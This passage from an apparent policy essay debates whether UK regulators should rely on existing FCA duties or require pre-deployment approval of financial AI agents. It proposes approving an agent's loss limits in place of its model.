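The FCA, the government and much of the industry favour relying on existing duties. The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI, and argues that flexible principles suit a fast-moving technology better than detailed rules. Rathi told MPs in October that he was not seeking new powers for now. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, warned against adding regulation prematurely, and TheCityUK, another industry group, asked for targeted clarity about existing rules. Banks have an interest in avoiding new rules, but they are right that duties based on outcomes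 do not go out of date when the technology changes.

Mills provides the best evidence for this side, though he didn't quite intend to. Developers released more than 20 frontier models between late 2025, when he started work, and July 2026. If an official review takes three months and a supplier updates its model every two months, a firm will always be running either an outdated version or an unapproved one.

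One argument for requiring approval before deployment is that fines cannot undo some harms. Fining a firm that has failed does not return a pensioner's savings, and a market crash hurts people who never dealt with the firm. The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that a public agency should approve some algorithms before companies sell them, as one does for medicines. OpenAI's leaders have made a related proposal for frontier models. Banks already need their supervisor's permission before they use their own risk models to calculate how much capital to hold.

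The FCA's October findings strengthen this case, because the firms that deployed tools before deciding who was responsible for them were already subject to duties meant to prevent this. Britain's regulators have also recognised that several laws can apply to an agent at once. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, which describes their joint paper of March 2026, argues that this exposes gaps that sector-by-sector regulation was not built to address.

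But an official test could fail in the same ways as a firm's own, for example by missing faults that appear only after someone raises an agent's target. A government certificate might even make matters worse if managers took it as a reason to stop checking.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by approving an agent's limits instead of its model. For agents that can trade or pay with other people's money without case-by-case approval, a firm would have to show in advance how much the agent could lose, what enforces that limit and who can raise it. The firm could then update the model freely and would need new approval only to widen the limits. This would not stop an insider trade of ordinary size or a hundred cautious agents selling at the same time. The FCA would therefore still need its powers to investigate and punish, as well as the ability to see activity across firms, which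 it is only beginning to build.
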